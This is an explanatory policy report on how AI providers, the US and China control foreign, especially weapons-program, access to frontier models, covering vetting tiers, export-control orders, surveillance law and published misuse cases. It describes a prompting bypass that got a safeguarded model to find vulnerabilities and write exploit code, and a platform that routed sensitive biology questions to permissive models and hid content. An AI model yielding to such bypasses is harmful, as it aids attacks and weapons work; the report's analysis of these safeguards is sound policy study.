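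Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its filters, checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Its program for security professionals gives the clearest measure of what successful applicants gain. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 with each tier's safeguards on simulated multi-stage cyber operations. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The lowest tier let four succeed, and the middle tier, for authorised attack testing, let 34 succeed (Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026)). Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier, which covers systems such as power grids. In cybersecurity, the vetting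 decision matters far more than any other safeguard a user meets, though biology could differ a lot.

Most of these conditions are aimed at a dishonest employee in an honest organisation. An insider-threat officer is useful if one scientist at a university is dishonest, but if the institute itself is the weapons program, it can appoint such an officer and truthfully answer every question on the form except the one about purpose. In 1986, for example, the University of Baghdad would have looked like a legitimate biology customer.

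The government route has the same weakness, because a government with an offensive program would also describe its work as "biodefence". The decision therefore depends on which governments the provider trusts. That is a foreign-policy judgment, and OpenAI is not obviously the best placed to make it, though it can consult the US government. The vetting is much more useful against the shell company in Dubai, which has no laboratory, biosafety officer or publications.

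### What DNA and chemical suppliers do

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for longer. Their software compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If a sequence matches, staff ask who the customers are, where they work and why they want the material. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, follow a common protocol, and the US health department has recommended screening since 2010. Screening was voluntary at first, so a buyer could look for a supplier that did not do it.

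DNA suppliers check the product first and examine the customer closely only when the product is sensitive, which avoids most of the 10,000 false alarms. This sequence is worth copying, and AI providers do something similar when they filter biology questions and vet the people who want the filters relaxed. However, software can compare a DNA order with a list, and the order goes to a physical address. A question about a laboratory method is different because it may be innocent, and the user can receive the answer anywhere.

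Chemical suppliers rely more on governments to screen customers. After Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, made with ingredients and equipment bought partly from Western firms, several countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. Exporters need a licence for the chemicals and equipment on the group's lists. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade with countries outside the treaty, including by requiring the buyer's government to certify how the chemicals will be used.

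Under this system, a licensing office can see orders from many sellers at once, which the growth-medium suppliers could not. AI providers have nothing comparable. If Anthropic turns down a suspicious biology institute, no rule requires it to tell OpenAI.

Screening by these suppliers also matters if AI screening fails, because a program still needs materials. RAND, a research organisation, argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends combining access restrictions with precursor screening, misuse detection and deterrence (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). The safeguards beyond access restrictions are weaker against a government with its own chemical industry and culture collections than against a terrorist group.

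### Proposals for closing the gaps

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 that AI policy is repeating the mistakes of spyware policy. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Some states never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. When one country tightened its rules, vendors set up subsidiaries elsewhere. For example, after export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Council argues that lists of companies and countries become outdated as companies restructure.

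The comparison with spyware holds on that point, but spyware sellers wanted the sales and moved around to avoid controls. With AI, the buyers use foreign subsidiaries, and the main sellers are a few large American companies that Washington can regulate directly. Controls on AI access should therefore be easier to enforce than controls on spyware, at least until companies outside American reach sell equally good models.

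The Council's main proposal is to require ownership disclosure at every level of the chain of AI resellers and business customers, and it suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as a start. At present, a provider may know its direct customer well but nothing about the people that customer serves. One example is the platform in Anthropic's report, whose users included virologists from military institutions. A disclosure requirement would give an honest platform a reason to ask who its users are, but it would do much less about the anonymous resellers who serve China, because they already break the providers' terms.

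A second proposal is to track individuals as well as companies. Spyware founders and staff often reappear at a new firm when the old one attracts attention, so the Council wants AI export policy to follow the officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries of restricted entities. This might catch a procurement agent whom a government uses repeatedly. Khan's network relied on a small group of associates over many years, and a record of their names would have been more useful than a record of their companies. Tracking individuals can also produce false matches on common names and unfairly mark someone for a past employer, and a program can avoid detection by sending someone new.

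The Council also wants the Treasury's screening of outbound investment to cover offensive AI capabilities. It wants allies to join in, since rules that bind only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google achieve little if Chinese labs can supply what those companies withhold.

The United States came closest to a legal KYC duty in this area in January 2024, when BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have affected a weapons program that downloads a model and rents a server to run it on. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors.

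The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. He left the other, on identity checks, in place, but BIS had not issued a final rule by then and the draft appears to have gone no further. In November 2026 BIS instead began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries such as China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). That gives data-centre operators a reason to find out where a customer's parent company is based, but it does not require them to check the identity of everyone who rents a server.

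## Government licensing of access to AI models

Until June 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves which foreigners could use their models. That month the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. According to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, this was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Four months later China proposed export licences for its own leading models. The American order applied to using a model on its developer's servers, while the Chinese draft mostly covers weights and the know-how behind them, so the two would affect a foreign weapons program very differently.

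### The order to Anthropic

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week later. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

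The government heard about this and pressed Anthropic to act. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the government asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave another reason for urgency, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

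Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

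The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

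If Anthropic's tests are right, hackers abroad lost little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though, and the government did not publish its own evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

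On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos without a licence. Fable still required a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available again on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions in July, according to National Law Review.

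The licence requirement lasted less than three weeks and concerned hacking, not weapons of mass destruction. But it changed what "voluntary" means in the June 2 executive order. At the July hearing, Kessler made clear that BIS could restrict the models of developers who skip the voluntary review.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. Weapons programs are a normal target for these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), US law lets Commerce require a licence for any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has used this power fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. For Fable and Mythos, however, Lutnick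 cited two other provisions.

A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Commerce's use of this section and asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process it requires. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that the law did not require one for the kind of letter Commerce had issued.

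The other is the military-intelligence rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In an ordinary case, BIS might tell a software company that it needs a licence to sell to a particular institute that works for Russian military intelligence. Lutnick applied the rule to every foreign person in the world, so people in countries such as Canada also lost access because of the risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

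One practical argument for a worldwide licensing requirement is that banning users in a few countries pushes them into other countries, where a provider often cannot tell them from anyone else, as the Singapore subsidiaries and the reseller market show. Mayer Brown lawyers, writing on Mondaq (2026), accept that the public record gives some factual basis for a risk from foreign military intelligence, but say there is no precedent for using that risk to justify a requirement that covers every country and use.

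### What counts as exporting a model

Even when BIS has a valid reason for a control, it can require an export licence only if something is being exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things a control might cover: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the running model.

Model weights fit existing export law best. A company exports them if an engineer sends the file to a colleague in Toronto. It probably also makes a "deemed export" if a Canadian employee opens the file in San Francisco, because the rules treat letting a foreigner see controlled technology in the United States as sending it to that person's home country. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them does not affect customers. It would affect the foreign researchers who build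 the model, including some who are needed to fix its safeguards.

Using a hosted model is harder to describe as an export. A researcher in Toronto who queries a model running on a server in the United States receives text, but never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The House of Representatives evidently found the law inadequate, and in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items.

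The best argument for treating access to a model as an export is probably that distillation can gradually turn access into a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue this but offers a close analogy against it. Programmers write software as source code, which a computer turns into the object code it runs. With enough effort, an engineer can work back from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access an export for AI models but not for ordinary software.

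Distillation has little to do with a weapons institute that only wants a model's help with its work. The security concern there is the help itself. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not make a chat session a release of technology under current law.

The theory that a model's answers can be controlled exports fits weapons work better. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to produce something on the control list, the explanation might be controlled technology, and sending it abroad would be an export in the usual sense. Lutnick's order did not rely on this theory. It covered whole models and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. A rule based on the theory would require a provider to decide which of its millions of answers were controlled,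 which is roughly what its safety filters already try to do.

Sanctions law can regulate services directly, so it avoids the export question. The Treasury already restricts certain cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single body of law squarely supports the June order. Forbidding American companies to serve a named weapons institute should be much easier than forbidding them to serve all foreigners, because sanctioning a named party is an ordinary use of these powers.

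No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so Commerce never had to defend its reading in court.

### The control on model weights

The United States once had a general control on AI models, but it never had any practical effect. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule is mostly remembered for its limits on chips, but it also added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 17 times the training compute of the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model described earlier, and reaching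 it would take a thousand chips more than three years at their rated speed.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default unless the destination was on a short list of allies. Companies based in allied countries could receive weights under an exception. The rule also put weights trained abroad under US jurisdiction if the data centre was built around American chips. It did not cover open-weight models, the models a weapons programme can most easily get.

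Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS only issued a press release, though many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, say that it rescinded the rule then. A year later, Congress's auditor, GAO, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the control had remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

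In theory, BIS could have reinstated the control without new rulemaking or notice, as National Law Review pointed out in July 2026. That possibility ended on November 19, 2026, when an interim final rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no new control on weights in its place.

### What US law controls now

The United States currently has no standing rule that requires a licence to let a foreigner use a hosted model, and its control list has no entry specifically for model weights. A developer can publish an open-weight model without US government approval. The November rule's licence requirement for chips in data centres applies to hardware.

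BIS could still send a letter about another model, and the company would probably comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did. A narrower letter, about one foreign institute that BIS suspects of weapons work, would have a stronger legal basis than the June order, because these letters are meant to stop weapons work. It would still be unclear whether remote use is an export. The 2018 Act may offer a way around that question, since it also authorises the President to regulate certain high-risk activities of US persons, whether or not an item crosses a border.

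All of these powers depend on the government knowing whom to name, and it has not kept its lists up to date. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global.

As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical thresholds for models of concern through a temporary category on its control list, so that developers know in advance whether a model needs a licence. China's draft works roughly this way.

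### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry, with the science ministry, published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 more technologies. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for 26, and most of the 40 concern AI.

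For large models, the licence would cover the weights and the private know-how behind them, such as source code, architecture and training methods. A model would need a licence if it met any of three criteria.

The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in 4E091. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by October 20 had used that much compute, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.

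The size test is two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 have passed it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. This test exists because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each fragment of text. One of the four is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and going by its name it has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion fragments, a made-up figure. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per fragment:

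- 6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about a ninth of the compute threshold, so the model would meet the size test but not the compute test. A developer could also avoid the size test by keeping a model just under the two-trillion threshold.

Under the ranking test, a model needs a licence if it is among the world's top ten in public evaluations. These can measure overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model. This is the vaguest test, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. Read broadly, it could cover a popular but fairly weak model.

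The draft does not cover hosted services, so a foreign customer could keep renting a Chinese model. The commerce ministry has said the restriction also does not apply to technology already made public through open weights or published papers. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the catalogue becomes final.

The draft also has an entry on pathogen modification, which is closer to biological weapons than anything in the model tests. But it covers the export of a laboratory technique, and would not stop a foreign laboratory from asking a Chinese model about such a technique.

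The bans and licences will apply only when the ministries put a final catalogue into effect. The public consultation closed on November 15. Since October 16, however, companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

Companies have to register if they sell a technology abroad, license it to a foreign party or pass control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can require registration in other cases. The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. The form asks about the recipient, the end use and exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this last category may refer to publishing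 a model's weights. If so, developers already have to tell the government before they release a large open-weight model.

### What a third country's program would lose

Suppose a government that is neither American nor Chinese has a secret biological weapons program. Its scientists use Claude through a trading company in a permitted country and also run a Chinese open-weight model on their own server.

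| What the program uses | US law after November 2026 | China's draft, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No standing licence rule, but BIS can impose one by letter, on disputed authority | Outside the draft |
| Closed weights | No entry on the control list | Licence above any of the three thresholds |
| New open-weight release | No licence | Probably a licence above any of the three thresholds |
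| Weights already downloaded | Unaffected | Unaffected |

If BIS repeated the June order, the scientists would lose the newest Claude models within hours. They would still have Anthropic's older models, those of other American companies and the Chinese model on their server, so the immediate loss would be small. The disruption might worry them more. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that it would harm countries building on American AI if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". A government hiding a weapons program has even more reason to dislike depending on a foreign supplier.

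A lasting licence requirement would hurt a secret program more than a shutdown would. Since June, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to collect data on citizenship, so it might be able to cut off only foreigners and keep American users connected. The trading company would then have to apply to the US government for a licence and say who wanted the model and why. A program that relies on secrecy would be unlikely to want to give that information to officials who can consult intelligence agencies. It would more likely give up the model or look for an American intermediary, in which case the provider would again have to find out who is behind a customer.

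The old control on weights, 4E091, would have barely hindered the program. The program was never going to receive a legal copy of Claude's weights, and the control did not affect renting or open-weight models. At most, it might have reduced the number of places abroad from which someone could steal a copy.

China's draft would not restrict the scientists' server or stop them from renting Chinese models, but it could prevent them from downloading the next generation of models. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. If publishing such weights needs a licence, Beijing could refuse to grant one. The program would then be limited to the models it already had, Chinese models small enough to avoid the thresholds, and open-weight models from other countries.

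Under a licensing system, the ministry could also let a friendly government have weights that it would not allow a developer to publish. This program would have to ask Beijing for weights it now downloads anonymously, and Beijing would learn who was asking. Whether that deterred the program would depend on relations between the two governments.

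## What a foreign AI service learns about a secret program

Even if the trading company never applies for a licence, Anthropic can work out a good deal about who is using Claude and why, because every question gives a provider information about its users.

### What one question leaves behind

Suppose an employee of the trading company has a laboratory freezer that keeps failing. He uploads the manual, with his colleagues' notes in the margins, and asks the model what an error code means.

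| What the provider receives | What it can give away |
|---|---|
| Account: name, email address, phone number | The user or a cover identity, and any other accounts with the same details |
| Payment: card and billing address | A bank, and often a second name |
| Connection: internet address and device | A location, or an attempt to hide one |
| Text: the question and the answer | The user's language, his field and what he does not know |
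| Files: the manual and the notes on it | Equipment, colleagues' names, sometimes a site |
| Timing: when the account is active | Working hours, public holidays and deadlines |

A careful user can fake account, payment and connection details with the same methods used to evade country bans, but the text, files and timing are harder to disguise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails for a supposed consulting firm in Hong Kong and hid their location with VPNs. The users wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

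Automated filters usually check a message first. Staff read far fewer messages, mainly those that the filters flag or that someone else has warned them about. Anthropic's investigators also follow leads from intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. They try to identify the person behind an account, and share what they learn with governments when they consider it relevant. If the customer came through a cloud platform or a reseller, that company may have its own copy of the messages.

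How long a provider keeps this data depends on the product and changes often. In 2025 OpenAI kept most API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API requests for 55 days. Anthropic kept consumer chats for 30 days, or up to five years if the user let it train on them, and could keep a conversation it had flagged as a violation for up to two years. Courts can also override a provider's policy. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

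Some business customers get "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store the content of their requests. It is meant for hospitals, banks and law firms, but it would also suit a weapons program. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the platform that gave military and civilian virologists access to Claude used such a service to hide content. Anthropic now argues that providers cannot safely offer advanced biology capabilities unless they retain some data.

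A program that distrusts American companies could rent a Chinese model, but a Chinese company would then hold the records, and the Chinese government can legally demand them. An American company might still see the program's queries. According to WDEZ, an American radio station, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations through Claude, some of them containing sensitive information, and trained on the answers. If so, some people who chose a Chinese service were also unknowingly sending their questions to Anthropic.

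### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies demand a foreigner's communications from an American company without a warrant for that person, as long as they believe the person is outside the United States. The company does not have to notice anything suspicious first. Each year a special court approves certifications that set the scope of collection. The agencies then choose their targets and order companies to help. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year.

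The trading company's staff in a permitted country would fit the description. The Act also lists the international spread of weapons of mass destruction among the subjects of foreign intelligence, so gathering information on a secret weapons program is one of its purposes. It covers "electronic communication service providers", according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). That definition probably includes an AI company that stores users' conversations, though the orders are secret.

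Under Section 702, an agency has to pick a target, such as a particular account, so it cannot search every Claude conversation for mentions of a pathogen. To pick a target, it needs a reason to suspect the user, which a provider's tip could supply. If the program used the same email address for its AI account and the trading company's other correspondence, the agency might also find the address by intercepting that correspondence, then ask for whatever the AI provider holds under it.

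Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the current certification expires. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* gives that date as March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that its supporters want to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority takes over, since that majority would probably reform the law.

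The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages. Either outcome would give a foreign weapons scientist almost no added protection. He would gain some if Congress let the surveillance authority expire in March 2027, but he cannot count on that, and American agencies could still intercept traffic abroad or break into his computer.

### Why harmless questions add up

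An analyst can learn more from a series of dull questions than from one alarming question. Suppose that over one spring five people use accounts that share a payment card:

- A technician asks about the freezer's error code.
- A clerk has a delivery note translated, and the address is a small town in the mountains.
- A personnel officer wants a job advertisement for a specialist in animal diseases, with housing provided.
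- An accountant asks for help shortening a report that the defence ministry expects by June 30.
- A scientist cannot explain why two measurements of the same sample disagree, and needs to before the end of June.

None of these questions would trigger a filter. Together they reveal the location of a site, some of its equipment, a gap in its staff, who pays for it, its deadline and a technical problem it has not solved. From them, an intelligence service would know where to point a satellite and whom to try to recruit. They do not prove that the site makes weapons, since an army veterinary laboratory could ask the same five questions.

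One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these campaigns in the user's province. The reports also described more than 100 tactics and named some AI models that the teams had tried. OpenAI could confirm only part of this from public posts. A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, fired the rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic therefore learned roughly when the test took place, that it had failed, and what the engineers did not understand.

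A provider can also learn more by linking accounts. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian freelance team building an autonomous drone swarm. Eight of the accounts had done only ordinary civilian work, so examining those eight alone would not have revealed the project.

Some users try to control what they reveal. A researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national program wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. This hid some of the science, but not the state funding or the reporting schedule.

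A program can also hide its purpose from its own scientists. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat organisation employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. Such scientists have no reason to be careful about what they tell a chatbot. A provider would also find no guilty intent in their messages, so it would have to recognise the program from the pattern of work and the institutions involved.

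### What providers have caught

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first substantial report on state-linked users in February 2024, after closing the accounts of five hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A group from Russian military intelligence had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. A North Korean group had looked for experts and organisations that work on defence issues or on North Korea's nuclear program, probably to send them deceptive emails.

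Google found similar behaviour a year later. North Korean groups used Gemini to research nuclear power plants in South Korea, and Chinese groups used it to research the US military, according to Fortune (2025). This was preparation for hacking or spying, and there is no sign that anyone learned nuclear engineering from Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that by November 2025 hackers were also using AI inside malware in live operations. However, the most common use in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is research and troubleshooting, as it is for other users.

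By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks and concluded that they mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Most of its published cases involve propaganda, fraud or hacking. In one, described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the users of a group of accounts probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs and uploaded a report on their own methods.

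Anthropic's September 2026 report deals much more directly with weapons. It covers six cases of conventional weapons work (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) as well as the five biological cases. The table lists some of them alongside Google's North Korean case.

| User | Model | Subject | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Claude | Guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Operation: fired a rocket, apparently without success |
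| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Claude | Goods with civilian and military uses | Operation: sought quotes while hiding the final user |
| Chinese military-industrial researcher | Claude | Jamming and suppressing air defences | Working software, with simulated targets in Taiwan |
| Virologists, with work planned at a military institute | Claude | Making a virus spread better and evade immunity | Research: grant application, then editing of results |
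| Researcher in a national program | Claude | Toxins | Research: computer design and progress reports |
| North Korean hacking groups | Gemini | South Korean nuclear plants | Research: looking up information |

Another Russian group, which Anthropic's evidence links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude in real break-ins. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. This was more clearly a military operation than the biological cases were.

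Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions in the biological cases, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In one case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weakest models for this work, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening the virus.

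Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is probably the most useful figure in the report because it comes from a systematic search rather than a selection of the worst cases. It shows that scientists at such institutions use Claude regularly.

All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Nobody outside can check the attributions, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

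### What governments tell their own officials

Governments know that foreign services collect this information, and many restrict their staff's use of them. In early 2025 the US Navy and NASA told employees not to use DeepSeek, whose privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, and several US states banned it from official devices. In the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Australia, Taiwan and other governments also issued bans.

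China, Russia and Iran have broader rules that would cover foreign chatbots. China's law on state secrets forbids putting classified information on the public internet without protection, and Chinese security authorities have warned staff about entering such material into AI tools. Russia has barred state bodies from using foreign software in the more important parts of its critical infrastructure since January 2025. During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's cybersecurity command told officials and their bodyguards to stop using devices connected to public networks, which would rule out using a hosted model.

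A weapons institute would presumably be under the strictest version of these rules. But officials do sometimes break rules when a tool is useful enough, and a rule about classified material would still allow many questions about unclassified subjects, such as freezers.

### Does secrecy rule out hosted models?

Some secretive officials have used foreign AI services for sensitive work, so it does not follow from the evidence above that every competent weapons program would avoid them. The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described covert operations to an American company, though the same reports mentioned Chinese models that colleagues ran locally. A Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious affairs had replaced many teams of analysts with a single one that used an AI assistant to run thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning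 to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

Metadata and flagged content linked the Chinese air-defence researcher to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. He ran a model on an internal network and could have done all the work there, but he also used Claude and put targets in Taiwan into the simulation. The most likely explanation is that Claude was better at the job. OpenAI could not say why the Chinese groups in its June report used ChatGPT even though they had good domestic models.

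These cases include only people whom a provider caught, so careful users are underrepresented. The lack of any published case of a confirmed biological, chemical or nuclear weapons program is also weak evidence that no such program rents a model. Suppose that five programs do, and that providers have a one in ten chance of exposing each of them in a given year. The chance of a year without a single case is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, compared with 100% if no program rents a model. A year without a case therefore makes the odds that no program is renting only about 1.7 times higher.

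The second limit is that police officers, propagandists and drone engineers risk much less than a weapons scientist does. China openly maintains an army and a police force, but a government that denies having a biological weapons program could face sanctions or an attack if a provider exposed it. Such a government has far more reason to enforce its own rules.

Most plausibly, a program would divide its work, keeping the core, such as data on agents or weapons designs, on its own machines and letting staff use hosted models for translation, software and purchasing. The Russian procurement case fits this, since each request looked ordinary by itself. How strictly a program would separate the two kinds of work probably depends on how much better the hosted model is than its own. Yet the freezer example suggests that the separation is hard to maintain, because questions outside the core can still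 reveal a good deal about it.

### Closing an account or watching it

A provider that finds a suspicious account can close it, which ends its help, or leave it open and learn more. Anthropic's standard practice is to ban the accounts, improve its filters and share information with authorities and other companies. A company has strong reasons to close such an account, because even a few more weeks of help to a weapons program could cause real harm, and it would not want to have to justify the delay to Congress.

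One argument for watching a secret program's accounts instead of banning them is that users can often replace accounts easily, but the provider cannot easily regain its insight into the program. When Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relays, the operator was back within days. Within weeks he was running development from consumer subscriptions under new identities. He also changed the platform so that it sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The ban therefore delayed the users somewhat and moved the most worrying questions to a company that may not have been watching for them.

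A provider can learn more about a user's activities by waiting to close the account. In October 2025 the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, so OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI would not have learned this if it had closed the account after the first request.

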